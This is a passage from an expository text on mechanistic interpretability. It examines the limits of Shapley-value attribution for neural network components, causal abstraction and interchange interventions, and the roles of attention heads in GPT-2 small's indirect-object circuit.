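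Negative values cause a similar problem for necessity. Suppose that head P alone pushes the network towards a wrong answer, giving a metric of −1, but adding head Q raises the metric to 1. Without P, the metric is 0 whether or not Q is present. P is necessary but scores ½(−1) + ½(1) = 0, while Q scores 1. A logit difference can be negative, and it can exceed the full model's value when researchers ablate a harmful head, so neither half of the result automatically applies to it.

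The result also requires i to be necessary in every condition, not only when the other components are intact. Suppose that one head produces the answer, a second disrupts it and a third blocks the disruption. Ablating only the blocker stops the behaviour, but the blocker is not needed if the disruptor is ablated too. The Shapley values are 5/6 for the head that produces the answer, 1/3 for the blocker and −1/6 for the disruptor.

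### Three criteria for a set

Circuit research usually tests sets of components rather than individual scores. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Write N for all the nodes of the model, C for the circuit, and v for the average logit difference when only the nodes in a set are intact. The criteria are:

- Faithfulness, as defined earlier: |v(N) − v(C)| is small.
- Completeness: the circuit and the model remain similar under the same damage. For every set K inside C, |v(C without K) − v(N without K)| is small.
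- Minimality: every node in the circuit matters in some condition. For each node i in C, there is a set K of other circuit nodes such that ablating i after K changes the metric substantially.

Completeness includes tests of sufficiency and necessity as special cases. If K is empty, it reduces to faithfulness, which tests sufficiency. If K is the whole circuit, it tests necessity by requiring the rest of the model to do no better than a fully ablated one. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) makes this connection and adds that the full model is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so a circuit can have both properties without being informative.

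Only minimality concerns individual nodes, and it is much weaker than necessity because a node only has to matter in one condition. In the four-head network at threshold 3, heads A and B form a faithful and minimal circuit. It is incomplete, because ablating A stops the behaviour in the circuit but not in the full network. Heads B, C and D also form a faithful circuit, although it leaves out A, the highest-scoring head. Only the circuit of all four heads meets all three criteria.

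Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small whose logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, recovering 87% of the performance. The circuit also passed the completeness test when they removed random sets of nodes or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets one node at a time, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, but its incompleteness was easier to show. For minimality, they found a condition for each node in which it changed the metric by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

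Later studies often test sufficiency and necessity separately. The search method in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) finds connections that are sufficient for distinguishing living things from objects. To test necessity, the paper also reports removing the 20 highest-ranked connections from the full models, after which faithfulness fell below 0.1 in all of them. Removing other sets of 20 did much less damage, and a new search found no strong backup circuit.

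Ablating a large set of components can damage a model simply by removing capacity. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of component types. In five models, ablating circuits of heads and MLP blocks usually did more damage than ablating the random set. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method for finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. A task may thus need components that many other tasks also need.

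### Irrelevant features with the highest scores

The strongest formal results on this subject concern a model's inputs. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) start from minimal sufficient sets, which are sets of features that guarantee a prediction but would no longer do so if any feature were dropped. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. By these definitions, every head in the four-head network at threshold 3 is relevant and none is necessary, because the minimal sufficient sets are A with any one other head, and B, C and D together.

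One of their functions has four inputs, each either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is 0. Otherwise it is 0. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0. Fixing the first three features at 1 guarantees this output, whatever x₄ is. Leaving any of the three free removes the guarantee. If x₃ is free, for instance, setting it to 0 while x₄ = 1 changes the output to 1. The first three features are therefore necessary and the fourth is irrelevant.

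In the usual game for input features, v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep their values and all combinations of the others are equally likely. The fourth feature's contribution depends only on how many of the first three are fixed:

| Fixed among x₁, x₂, x₃ | v with x₄ free | v with x₄ fixed at 1 | Contribution of x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
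| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a weight of 1/4, so the irrelevant feature scores 11/64, or about 0.17. The four scores must add up to 0 − 3/16, which leaves −23/192, or about −0.12, for each relevant feature. The irrelevant feature has the largest score, even in absolute value.

This is consistent with the dummy axiom, because fixing x₄ at 1 changes the average output when some of the other features are free, and the score measures such changes. x₄ is still irrelevant because relevance depends on whether a feature helps guarantee the actual prediction, and fixing x₄ plays no part in guaranteeing the output of 0.

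Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four up. For every odd number of features from three up, they also construct functions in which a relevant feature scores zero. These proofs rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show how common the problem is. For five features, their formula guarantees that at least 14 of the about 4.3 billion possible functions have a relevant feature that scores zero. They call such bounds loose, so the true number may be much higher.

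The numbers do not carry over directly to components, because ablating a head differs from averaging over the values of an input. The mismatch between the metric and the question does carry over. Suppose that a model gives the right answer when its logit difference is above zero, and that three heads P, Q and R produce these results:

| Intact heads | Logit difference | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|
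| none | −5 | no |
| P only, or Q only | −4 | no |
| R, with at most one of P and Q | −1 | no |
| P and Q, with or without R | 1 | yes |

The model answers correctly only if P and Q are both intact, and R never affects whether the answer is correct. But R reduces the error when P or Q is missing, so it scores 7/3, while P and Q score 11/6 each. If the metric is instead 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, P and Q score 1/2 each and R scores 0.

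### Changing the game instead of the Shapley value

The main reply to these results came from the critics themselves in 2024, when Huang and Marques-Silva, writing with Olivier Létoffé, argued that the choice of v was entirely at fault. They proposed a game in which v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, or one close enough to it, and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the example with four inputs, the first three features score 1/3 each and the fourth scores 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the idea to Shapley and Shubik's 1954 work on voting power, meaning how often a voter is critical to a decision.

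*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* had already warned that corrected scores would probably be hard to compute, since deciding whether a feature is relevant can itself be hard. Létoffé and colleagues confirm this for certain logic circuits. The usual scores have a fast exact algorithm for these circuits, but computing the corrected ones is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. They also tried a version that is easier to compute, which averages whether the prediction stays the same. It removed every misranking they had found in six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs, but for models with only two outputs it can have the same flaws as the usual scores.

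The tool nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores by checking guarantees only against a sample of inputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares its rankings with those of SHAP, the most widely used tool for Shapley scores of input features. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top-ranked features, average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. The choice of game can therefore change which features appear most important.

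Applying the correction to components requires another change, because restoring another component to a network can stop a behaviour, as in the previous section's cancelling game. With input features, once a set guarantees a prediction, fixing more features cannot undo the guarantee. A comparable game for components would give a set the value 1 only if the behaviour occurs in every combination that includes the set. Checking this could require many more ablations.

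Even in the corrected game, a high score does not by itself show that a component is necessary or sufficient. The four-head network's metric is already of the recommended kind, because it is always 0 or 1 and adding a head never lowers it. In such a game, a positive score shows that a component belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. A score of 1 shows that the component is both necessary and sufficient, because no score is negative and the scores sum to 1, so every other component must be a dummy. A score between 0 and 1 may not settle either question, as with A's score of 1/2 at all three thresholds.

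## Why a score cannot say what a component computes

A researcher who has the whole table v(S) can work out necessity, sufficiency and interactions from it, even when the Shapley values do not show them. The table does not determine a component's causal role, because two networks can have identical tables while their components compute different things. Finding that role takes experiments that change the information a component carries, whereas ablation only removes it.

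### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between relevance and role with birdsong. If neuroscientists briefly silence a song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the singing worsens temporarily, then recovers. Together, the results suggest that sudden silencing also disrupts circuits further along, so its effect doesn't isolate what the region itself does. Someone who knew only the first result might conclude that the region produces the song.

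Hu and colleagues cite evidence of a similar effect in language models, where later components partly compensate for ablated attention heads by an amount that varies from input to input. The measured effect of an ablation therefore depends on both the component and how the rest of the network responds.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the definition of causation that most of this research relies on. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. One successful ablation is enough to meet this condition. A claim about X's causal role is much larger, since it covers how Y changes across all the values X can take and where those values come from.

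Even careful ablation may establish only that a component is relevant. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports five attention heads whose effects held up on new data and exceeded those of random heads and of comparable heads in the same layers. The evidence that these heads were specific to the task was not robust, so a label naming the task would go beyond the result. The paper also describes an easy mistake, which is to zero a head's channels after the attention block has mixed the outputs of all its heads. This removes part of the mixture instead of one head. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

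To determine what a relevant component does, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation it supposedly performs and deriving predictions from it. The predictions should cover where an effect will appear, which later quantities will change and how, and which will stay the same. For example, if a head copies a name, replacing "Mary" with "Anna" in what the head reads should raise the logit of "Anna" and leave the logits of unrelated words unchanged.

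### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction, a theory of when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network, makes such predictions precise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. One of the paper's examples is a task with four shapes as input. The answer is True if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and False if only one pair matches.

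A simple algorithm solves the task with two intermediate variables. Y₁ is True if the first pair matches, Y₂ is True if the second pair matches, and the output is True if Y₁ = Y₂. A network could give all the right answers without having any part that corresponds to Y₁. Checking whether it has one takes four steps:

1. Write the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each one that determines its value from the others. The network's variables are its inputs, activations and outputs.
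2. Propose an alignment. This assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and a translation from the group's activations to the variable's values. The alignment ignores any activations left over.
3. Intervene on both models, by fixing some variables at chosen values and letting the others follow their rules.
4. Compare the results. Translating the network's state after an intervention must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and running the algorithm with it.

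If L is the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention, step 4 requires that

τ(L under i) = H under ω(i),

where τ translates states and ω translates interventions. If this holds for every intervention that has a translation, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

Most possible activations have no obvious translation, because they never occur on any input. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using only activations that do occur. Researchers run the network on a "source" input and record the activations of one group. They then run it on a "base" input, replacing the group's activations with the recorded ones. They make the same exchange in the algorithm to predict what the network should output.

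Suppose the base is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), so Y₁ is True, Y₂ is False and the answer is False. The source is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), for which Y₁ is False. Inserting the source's Y₁ into the base makes both variables False, so the algorithm now outputs True. If a group of neurons carries Y₁, replacing its activations with those from the source should flip the network's answer too. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to work this way. Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 pairs of base and source for replacing one variable, and 531,441 combinations for replacing both from separate sources. The network's output matched the algorithm's in every case.

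Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of exchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the source and base are always the same input, an exchange changes nothing, and the measure is just how often the two outputs agree without intervention. If two answers are equally common, guessing would score about ½.

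*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because researchers first propose an algorithm and then search for its variables in the network. The accuracy applies only to the proposed algorithm, and a high value does not rule out that another algorithm would fit equally well.

Within the same theory, Geiger and colleagues treat ablation as a test of an algorithm with only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether researchers have ablated the component. No variable represents the name, number or comparison that the component might carry, so in their view ablation can test whether a model uses a concept but does not show how. A coalition game of n components has one ablation switch for each component.

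### Two networks that compute XOR

The smallest example uses two bits, x₁ and x₂. Their exclusive or, written x₁ XOR x₂, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two networks compute it, each with components A and B that feed into an output unit, which computes A XOR B. In the "straight" network, A carries x₁ and B carries x₂. The "crossed" network swaps the inputs, so A carries x₂ and B carries x₁.

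Ablation sets a component to 0, and the metric is accuracy over the four possible inputs:

| Intact components | Output, straight network | Output, crossed network | Accuracy in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| A | x₁ | x₂ | ½ |
| B | x₂ | x₁ | ½ |
| A, B | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | 1 |

One bit alone gives the right answer only when the other bit is 0, which is half the time. Each component therefore has the same Shapley value in both networks:

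φ = ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = ¼.

Ablating to 1 instead of 0 gives the same accuracies.

An interchange intervention distinguishes the two networks. If we use (0,0) as the base and (1,0) as the source, we can copy A's activation from the source run into the base run. In the straight network, A carries x₁, so it changes from 0 to 1 and the output becomes 1. In the crossed network, A carries x₂, which is 0 in both inputs, so the output stays 0. Over all 16 pairs of base and source, the hypothesis that A carries x₁ has an interchange intervention accuracy of 1 in the straight network and ½ in the crossed one.

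The two networks in this example have the same table of accuracies, so any score calculated from it must be the same for both, including the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the dividends. But A's role differs between the networks, so no calculation from this table can recover that role.

Each network has one component for each bit, but which component handles which bit matters to anyone who wants to change the network. To stop it from using x₁, a researcher has to alter A in the straight network and B in the crossed one.

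### Computing early and computing late

In the XOR pair, exchanging a component's whole activation was enough. A harder case has two components, A and B. A receives the input, B receives A's output, and B's output is the answer. A can hold two numbers.

- In the "early" chain, A computes x₁ XOR x₂ and stores the result as its first number. Its second number is always 0. B copies the first number to the output.
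- In the "late" chain, A copies the two bits, x₁ and x₂. B computes their XOR.

Ablation again sets a component's output to 0. The table compares every ablation with two kinds of exchange:

| Experiment | Output, early chain | Output, late chain |
|---|---|---|
| Both components intact | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| A, B or both ablated | 0 | 0 |
| All of A's activation, or all of B's, copied from a source | the source's XOR | the source's XOR |
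| Only A's first number copied from source (1,1) into base (0,0) | 0 | 1 |

The accuracies are ½, ½, ½ and 1, as before, and each component scores ¼ in both chains. Swapping A's whole activation does not distinguish the two chains, because B turns the source's two bits into the same answer that the early chain has already computed.

Only the last experiment distinguishes the chains. In the early chain, A stores (0,0) for both inputs because the XOR is 0 each time, so copying any part of A's value has no effect. In the late chain, A stores (0,0) for the base and (1,1) for the source. Copying only the first number from the source into the base produces (1,0), and B outputs 1, although it outputs 0 for both original inputs. B must have combined a bit from one input with a bit from the other, so the XOR is computed after A.

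A researcher could also read A's activations directly and find that the two bits are present only in the late chain, but reading alone would not always be enough. Suppose that A stores x₁, x₂ and their XOR, and that B copies only the XOR. Both bits are readable in A, but A has already computed the XOR, so exchanging A's copy of x₁ has no effect on B. Millière and Buckner compare such readings to working out a word from the ripples after its block letters are thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might manage it, but this would not show that the pond uses the word for anything.

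### Exchanging parts of activations in trained networks

The parts of a trained network's activations are not labelled, and they may not be separate neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a small network that computes whether both of its inputs are true. The network always answers correctly, but its hidden layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. If researchers replace one neuron's value with its value from another run, the results do not match the obvious algorithm. They match perfectly if the researchers first rotate the activations back, then make the replacement and restore the rotation.

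Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a suitable rotation by gradient descent without changing the network. They used it on two trained networks that turned out to resemble the two chains.

The first was a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects, as in the task with shapes. In its first layer, the search found directions that matched the variables "left pair equal" and "right pair equal" with an accuracy of up to 1.00. The best match among groups of whole neurons reached 0.73. Geiger and colleagues then tested whether any part of the "left pair equal" directions held the identity of the first object. The accuracy was about 0.5, no better than guessing. The network appears to store the result of the comparison, as A does in the early chain.

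The other network was BERT, a language model further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differ by one word, so that "A man is talking to someone in a taxi", for example, implies the same sentence with "car". The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the first word implies the second, and the first search found directions for it in layer 9 with an accuracy of 1.00. But here the second search also succeeded, finding the identity of an individual word in part of those directions with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. The first search alone would have suggested that the representation stored a relation between the two words, when it stored the words themselves, as in the late chain.

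The positive result for BERT is stronger evidence than the negative result for the equality network, because a search limited to rotations can miss an identity that the network stores in a more complicated way.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, met the same difficulty with addition. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, and searched each of its 12 layers for several quantities. The hypothesis that a layer carries the full sum X + Y + Z, which they call trivial, had perfect accuracy in every layer, even those where the model had not yet added anything, because a part that contains all three numbers passes the test as easily as a part that contains their sum.

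The other hypotheses showed where the addition takes place. Up to layer 4, the search could find X, Y and Z separately, so the model had not yet combined them. By layer 11, the search could find only the full sum. In between, no informative hypothesis fitted perfectly, though X + Y fitted better than the other two partial sums. Pîslar and colleagues think this is because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to Z while it processes Y.

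Intermediate accuracies like these are also hard to interpret. If 70% of exchanges succeed, the algorithm may be mostly right, or it may be a misleading description that often predicts the right answer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore assign different inputs to different algorithms. When they tried this in layer 7 on the addition task, the combined algorithms covered more inputs at high accuracy than any single algorithm did.

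### Passing information on and adding it

The chains also raise the question of whether a component deserves credit for information it only relays. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with late trains. Train A's delay makes train B late, and B's delay makes train C late. B's intrinsic contribution is how much less late C would be if B had added nothing to the delay it inherited from A, rather than if B had arrived on time.

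To define it, Janzing and colleagues write each variable as

X(j) = f(parents of X(j), N(j)),

where the noise term N(j) is whatever X(j) adds of its own, independently of all the other noise terms. Substituting these equations into one another expresses the target X(n) in terms of noise alone. If the noise terms in a set T are already known, the contribution of X(j) is the further drop in uncertainty from learning N(j):

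ψ(X(n) | N(T)) − ψ(X(n) | N(j), N(T)).

Here ψ measures the remaining uncertainty, for example as entropy in bits. The result depends on T, so Janzing and colleagues average it over all orders in which the noise terms could become known, which gives a Shapley value.

Suppose that X₁ is a fair coin, X₂ copies X₁, and X₃ copies X₂. The uncertainty about X₃ is one bit. Since X₂ has no noise of its own, its intrinsic contribution is 0, and X₁ receives the whole bit. In a second game, the players are the variables themselves, and a variable joins by being set directly. Setting either X₁ or X₂ removes all uncertainty about X₃, so each scores half a bit. X₂ therefore scores 0 in the first game and half a bit in the second, although both games use the same Shapley formula.

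Ablation is closer to the game in which people set the variables, because it overwrites a component's output regardless of what the component received. Ablating a relay therefore removes everything that passes through it. Janzing and colleagues give a similar example in which the driver of a bank's money transporter could steal the cargo. In one sense the driver has a large influence on the bank's revenue, but few people would list the driver among the factors that explain it.

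Intrinsic contributions depend on which variables the model includes. If an analyst leaves X₁ out of the example, X₂ appears to be the origin of the coin flip and receives the whole bit. Similarly, someone who studies only the later layers of a network could credit them with information that came from earlier layers.

The measure also has limited use for an ordinary network, whose input fully determines its activations. All the noise is in the input, so every component has an intrinsic contribution of zero. This includes A in the early chain and B in the late one, although each computes the XOR in its own chain. The XOR turns two bits into one, which adds no information and discards some. Intrinsic contributions can therefore distinguish a source of information from a relay, but not a relay from a component that computes something with what it receives.

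### Whether richer metrics close the gap

The examples so far have used accuracy averaged over all inputs, which discards much of the information from an ablation. Dixit and colleagues keep more of it with "Shapley modes", which give a component a separate score for every pixel, token or logit. A defender of Shapley values could argue that the XOR pair only shows the weakness of a coarse metric, and that detailed scores would reveal the components' roles.

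For the XOR pair, this is correct. Calculating A's score separately for each input gives:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A's score, straight network | A's score, crossed network |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | ¼ | ¼ |

The averages are equal, but the scores for (1,0) and (0,1) show which bit A carries. For (1,1), A scores 0 although it carries a 1, because the outputs for that input form the cancelling game described earlier.

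Scoring a more detailed output than accuracy can also narrow down what a component does. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Dixit and colleagues found that the neurons that contributed to recognising a 4 largely overlapped with those for a 9. A neuron that contributes to both might raise the logits of both digits, or it might lower the logits of other digits that resemble them. Removing it could reduce accuracy by the same amount in either case, but separate scores for each logit would distinguish them.

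No such refinement can distinguish the early chain from the late chain. The two chains have exactly the same output on every input and for every combination of ablated components, so every score for every output element must also be the same, however many elements the output has. Dixit and colleagues also plan to extend their method to interactions between pairs of units, but interaction scores are computed from the same ablations and would also be equal.

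Changing the players can help where changing the metric does not. If A's two numbers are separate players, ablating the second has no effect in the early chain but changes the output to x₁ in the late chain. This works because the chains store each quantity in a separate number. In the equality network that Geiger and colleagues studied, individual neurons would have been the wrong players because the relevant parts were directions spread across many neurons. The researchers needed a hypothesis about the algorithm to find those directions.

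Researchers can also build a game from exchanges, which replace a component's activation with its activation on another input instead of a constant. With (1,0) as the original input and (0,0) as the replacement, A scores 1 in the straight network and 0 in the crossed one. The score is informative here because the researchers know both inputs and what each hypothesis predicts for them. If they average the accuracies over all pairs of inputs before calculating the score, it no longer distinguishes the two networks. Even without averaging, the score can't distinguish the two chains as long as each exchange replaces a whole activation.

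## What averaging hides in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit

Most of the networks discussed so far were toys whose workings were known in advance. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small comes closest to this in a real language model, because Wang and colleagues worked out the roles of its 26 heads without using Shapley values. Later work, such as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), still describes the heads by those roles. Researchers can therefore compare a head's average effect with its known role.

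### Two effects for every head

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured each head's effect in two ways on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The clean prompt in each pair repeats a name, like "John" in the earlier example. The corrupted prompt uses the same template with new names, none of them repeated. The metric is again the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".

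- The clean-run effect is how far the logit difference falls in the noising test described earlier, which puts the head's corrupted output into the clean run.
- The corrupted-run effect is how far it rises in the denoising test, which puts the head's clean output into the corrupted run.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these the natural and pure indirect effects. The interaction is the clean-run effect minus the corrupted-run effect, so it is zero if the head has the same effect whichever prompt the rest of the model is processing.

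The head and everything else in the model can be treated as two players, each of which is intact when it works from the clean prompt. The head joins first in one of the two possible orders and contributes its corrupted-run effect. In the other order it joins last and contributes its clean-run effect. Its Shapley value in this small game is therefore

φ(head) = ½ × (corrupted-run effect + clean-run effect).

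The interaction is the pair's dividend, and the formula gives half of it to the head.

Inserting the clean output of the name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from 0) into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, because that output carries "Mary". Corrupting L9H9's output in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because other heads make up for most of the loss. The mean of the two effects is 1.43, which is not close to either.

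This 1.43 is not L9H9's Shapley value in a game over all 144 heads. In that game, if ablation uses the same corrupted outputs, the clean-run effect is what L9H9 contributes when it joins last, which happens in 1/144 of the orders. The corrupted-run effect is not L9H9's contribution to any coalition, because it comes from copying the head's clean-run output into the corrupted run, whereas an intact head in a coalition computes its output from an input that depends on which other heads are ablated.

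The distinction matters for name movers, which rely on S-inhibition heads to steer their attention away from "John". *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* reports contributions in a game with a slightly different list of 26 heads, using mean ablation. Adding L9H9 lowers the logit difference by 0.525 when all the other heads in the game are ablated, but raises it by 2.035 in the most favourable combination reported. L9H9's clean output helps in the corrupted run because the S-inhibition heads had already steered its attention away from "John" when the researchers recorded it.

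### Similar averages, different roles

The same calculation for other heads, from the values that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report, gives:

| Head | Role | Corrupted-run effect | Clean-run effect | Interaction | Mean of the two effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1.43 |
| L10H0 | name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 | 0.60 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 0.60 |
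| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 0.55 |
| L7H3 | S-inhibition | 0.127 | 0.505 | 0.378 | 0.32 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 0.31 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 | −1.43 |

L10H0 and L8H6 have means of 0.600 and 0.597, a difference well within the measurement error. L10H0 copies "Mary" to the output, while L8H6 changes where the name movers attend and copies no name itself. Someone who saw only the means would have no reason to give these heads different roles. L9H6 and L7H3 are a similar pair.

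L5H5 contributes almost entirely through interaction with the rest of the model. It helps to signal that "John" has occurred before. Inserting that signal into the corrupted run has almost no effect, but removing it from the clean run lowers the metric by 1.082. Averaging the two effects attributes about half of this drop to L5H5 and the other half to the rest of the model.

For the negative name mover L10H7, both effects are negative, so the mean of −1.43 correctly shows that the head lowers the logit difference. Ranking heads by absolute value would place it level with L9H9, which raises the logit difference.

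Reporting both effects preserves much of what the mean loses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the name movers have negative interactions. The duplicate token, induction, previous token and S-inhibition heads have positive interactions, and their corrupted-run effects are mostly near zero. The negative name movers have strongly negative corrupted-run effects. These patterns match the groups that Wang and colleagues had already identified. Without those groups, the patterns would have been much harder to interpret.

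Two numbers per head still don't show which heads work together. L5H5 and L10H7 both have positive interactions with the rest of the model, but ablating L8H6 changes their effects in opposite directions. L5H5's clean-run effect falls from 1.08 to 0.58, because L8H6 passes on the signal that L5H5 helps to produce. L10H7's effect rises from −1.25 to −0.62, halving its harm.

Measurements on pairs of heads also agree with other parts of the circuit diagram. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* found that cooperation was strongest between the induction head L5H5 and the S-inhibition heads, and redundancy was strongest between L5H5 and the duplicate token head L3H0. Wang and colleagues had described these last two heads as supplying the same signal by different routes. Both results depend on entries for individual pairs, which averaging would have merged with all the others.

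### How the corrupted prompt changes the result

The size of the interaction depends on the experiment as well as the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δ(head)ᵀ H δ(rest),

where δ(head) is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ(rest) is the change in everything that bypasses the head. H contains the second derivatives of the logit difference, averaged over the region between the runs. The interaction is therefore zero if either change is zero, or if the later layers simply add the two changes together.

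With the corrupted prompts described above, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads by the two effects correlate at only 0.509. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the correlation rises to 0.919. A swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so the outputs of heads that detect repetition presumably change little. All four induction heads would then drop out of the top 26 by clean-run effect, although L5H5 ranks second with the original corrupted prompts. A Shapley value computed with the swapped prompts could understate these heads' importance for the same reason, no matter how many coalitions the researchers sampled.

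Researchers test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from short programs, because the right answer is known. These models can make single scores seem to work better than they do. In 99 of the 129 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs, so a head's two effects were equal and averaging them lost nothing.

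Averaging over prompts also hides variation. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the corrupted-run effect across prompts exceeded the absolute value of its mean. The averages above are precise because there were 1,000 prompt pairs, but they are poor estimates of a head's effect on any one prompt.

### Heads that harm and then help

Some heads reverse their effect on the answer when other heads are ablated. In the intact model, L10H7 lowered the logit difference by 1.25, but after Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers, it raised the difference by 0.27. L11H2, a backup name mover, went from lowering the difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

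A head's effect can change sign even when the head keeps doing the same thing. Earlier research found that L10H7 suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict. With the name movers intact, that token is usually "Mary", so suppressing it hurts performance. Without them, the model may favor "John" instead, and suppressing "John" helps. Averaging the effects with the name movers (−1.25) and without them (0.27) gives −0.49, which describes neither case.

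The name mover L9H6 shows a different kind of reversal. Patching its clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 1.085, but corrupting its output in the clean run also raises the logit difference, by 0.473. A researcher who tested only the clean run would conclude that it harms the task.

Labels based on a single condition can also mislead. Wang and colleagues chose eight backup heads by their direct effect on the output after ablating the name movers, and found that four of them behaved like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of those four, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, had about the same total effect whether or not the name movers were intact. L10H2, which attends equally to both names, fits the backup label better, since its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated.

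### The circuit and the other 118 heads

The reversals also occur in whole groups of heads. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts did not cause this result.

The reason is that the 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact but lower it once the circuit is ablated. Ablating these heads alone reduced the difference by 1.44, while ablating them after the circuit increased it by 1.08. The intact model's average logit difference is about 3.56, so without the circuit the wrong name gets the higher logit, and the remaining heads contribute to that error.

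If the circuit and the other heads are the two players, the other heads have a Shapley value of

½ × 1.44 + ½ × (−1.08) = 0.18.

The circuit has a value of about 3.50 and the other 118 heads have a value of 0.18. These add up to 3.68, as efficiency requires. The other heads affect the task in both conditions, but the effects nearly cancel, so their low value doesn't show that they hardly matter.

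The 1.44 figure also measures how unfaithful the circuit is under this ablation. Wang and colleagues reported 0.46. They replaced outputs with averages over many prompts, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced them at every position in the text with outputs from each prompt's corrupted partner. The circuit's measured faithfulness therefore also depends on the ablation method.

### Searching for backups directly

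Researchers can choose one condition and measure what changes, instead of averaging over conditions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this to find the circuit's backup heads. Ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the documented backup heads' direct contribution to the output rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

The method has four steps:

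1. Choose a primary set of components, in this case the three name movers.
2. Ablate each of the other 141 heads on its own, and measure how much the output changes.
3. Ablate the primary set, then ablate each of the 141 heads in turn as well, and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 3, and rank the heads by the result.

The measure of effect size covers the logits of the whole vocabulary, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability, so researchers don't need to know the right answer to use it. The score subtracts the effect a head had before, so it is high for a backup head, whose effect grows, and near zero for a head whose effect stays about the same.

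Gong and colleagues tested whether the ranking put the eight documented backup heads above the other heads. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Guessing would give 0.5. The new method scored 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

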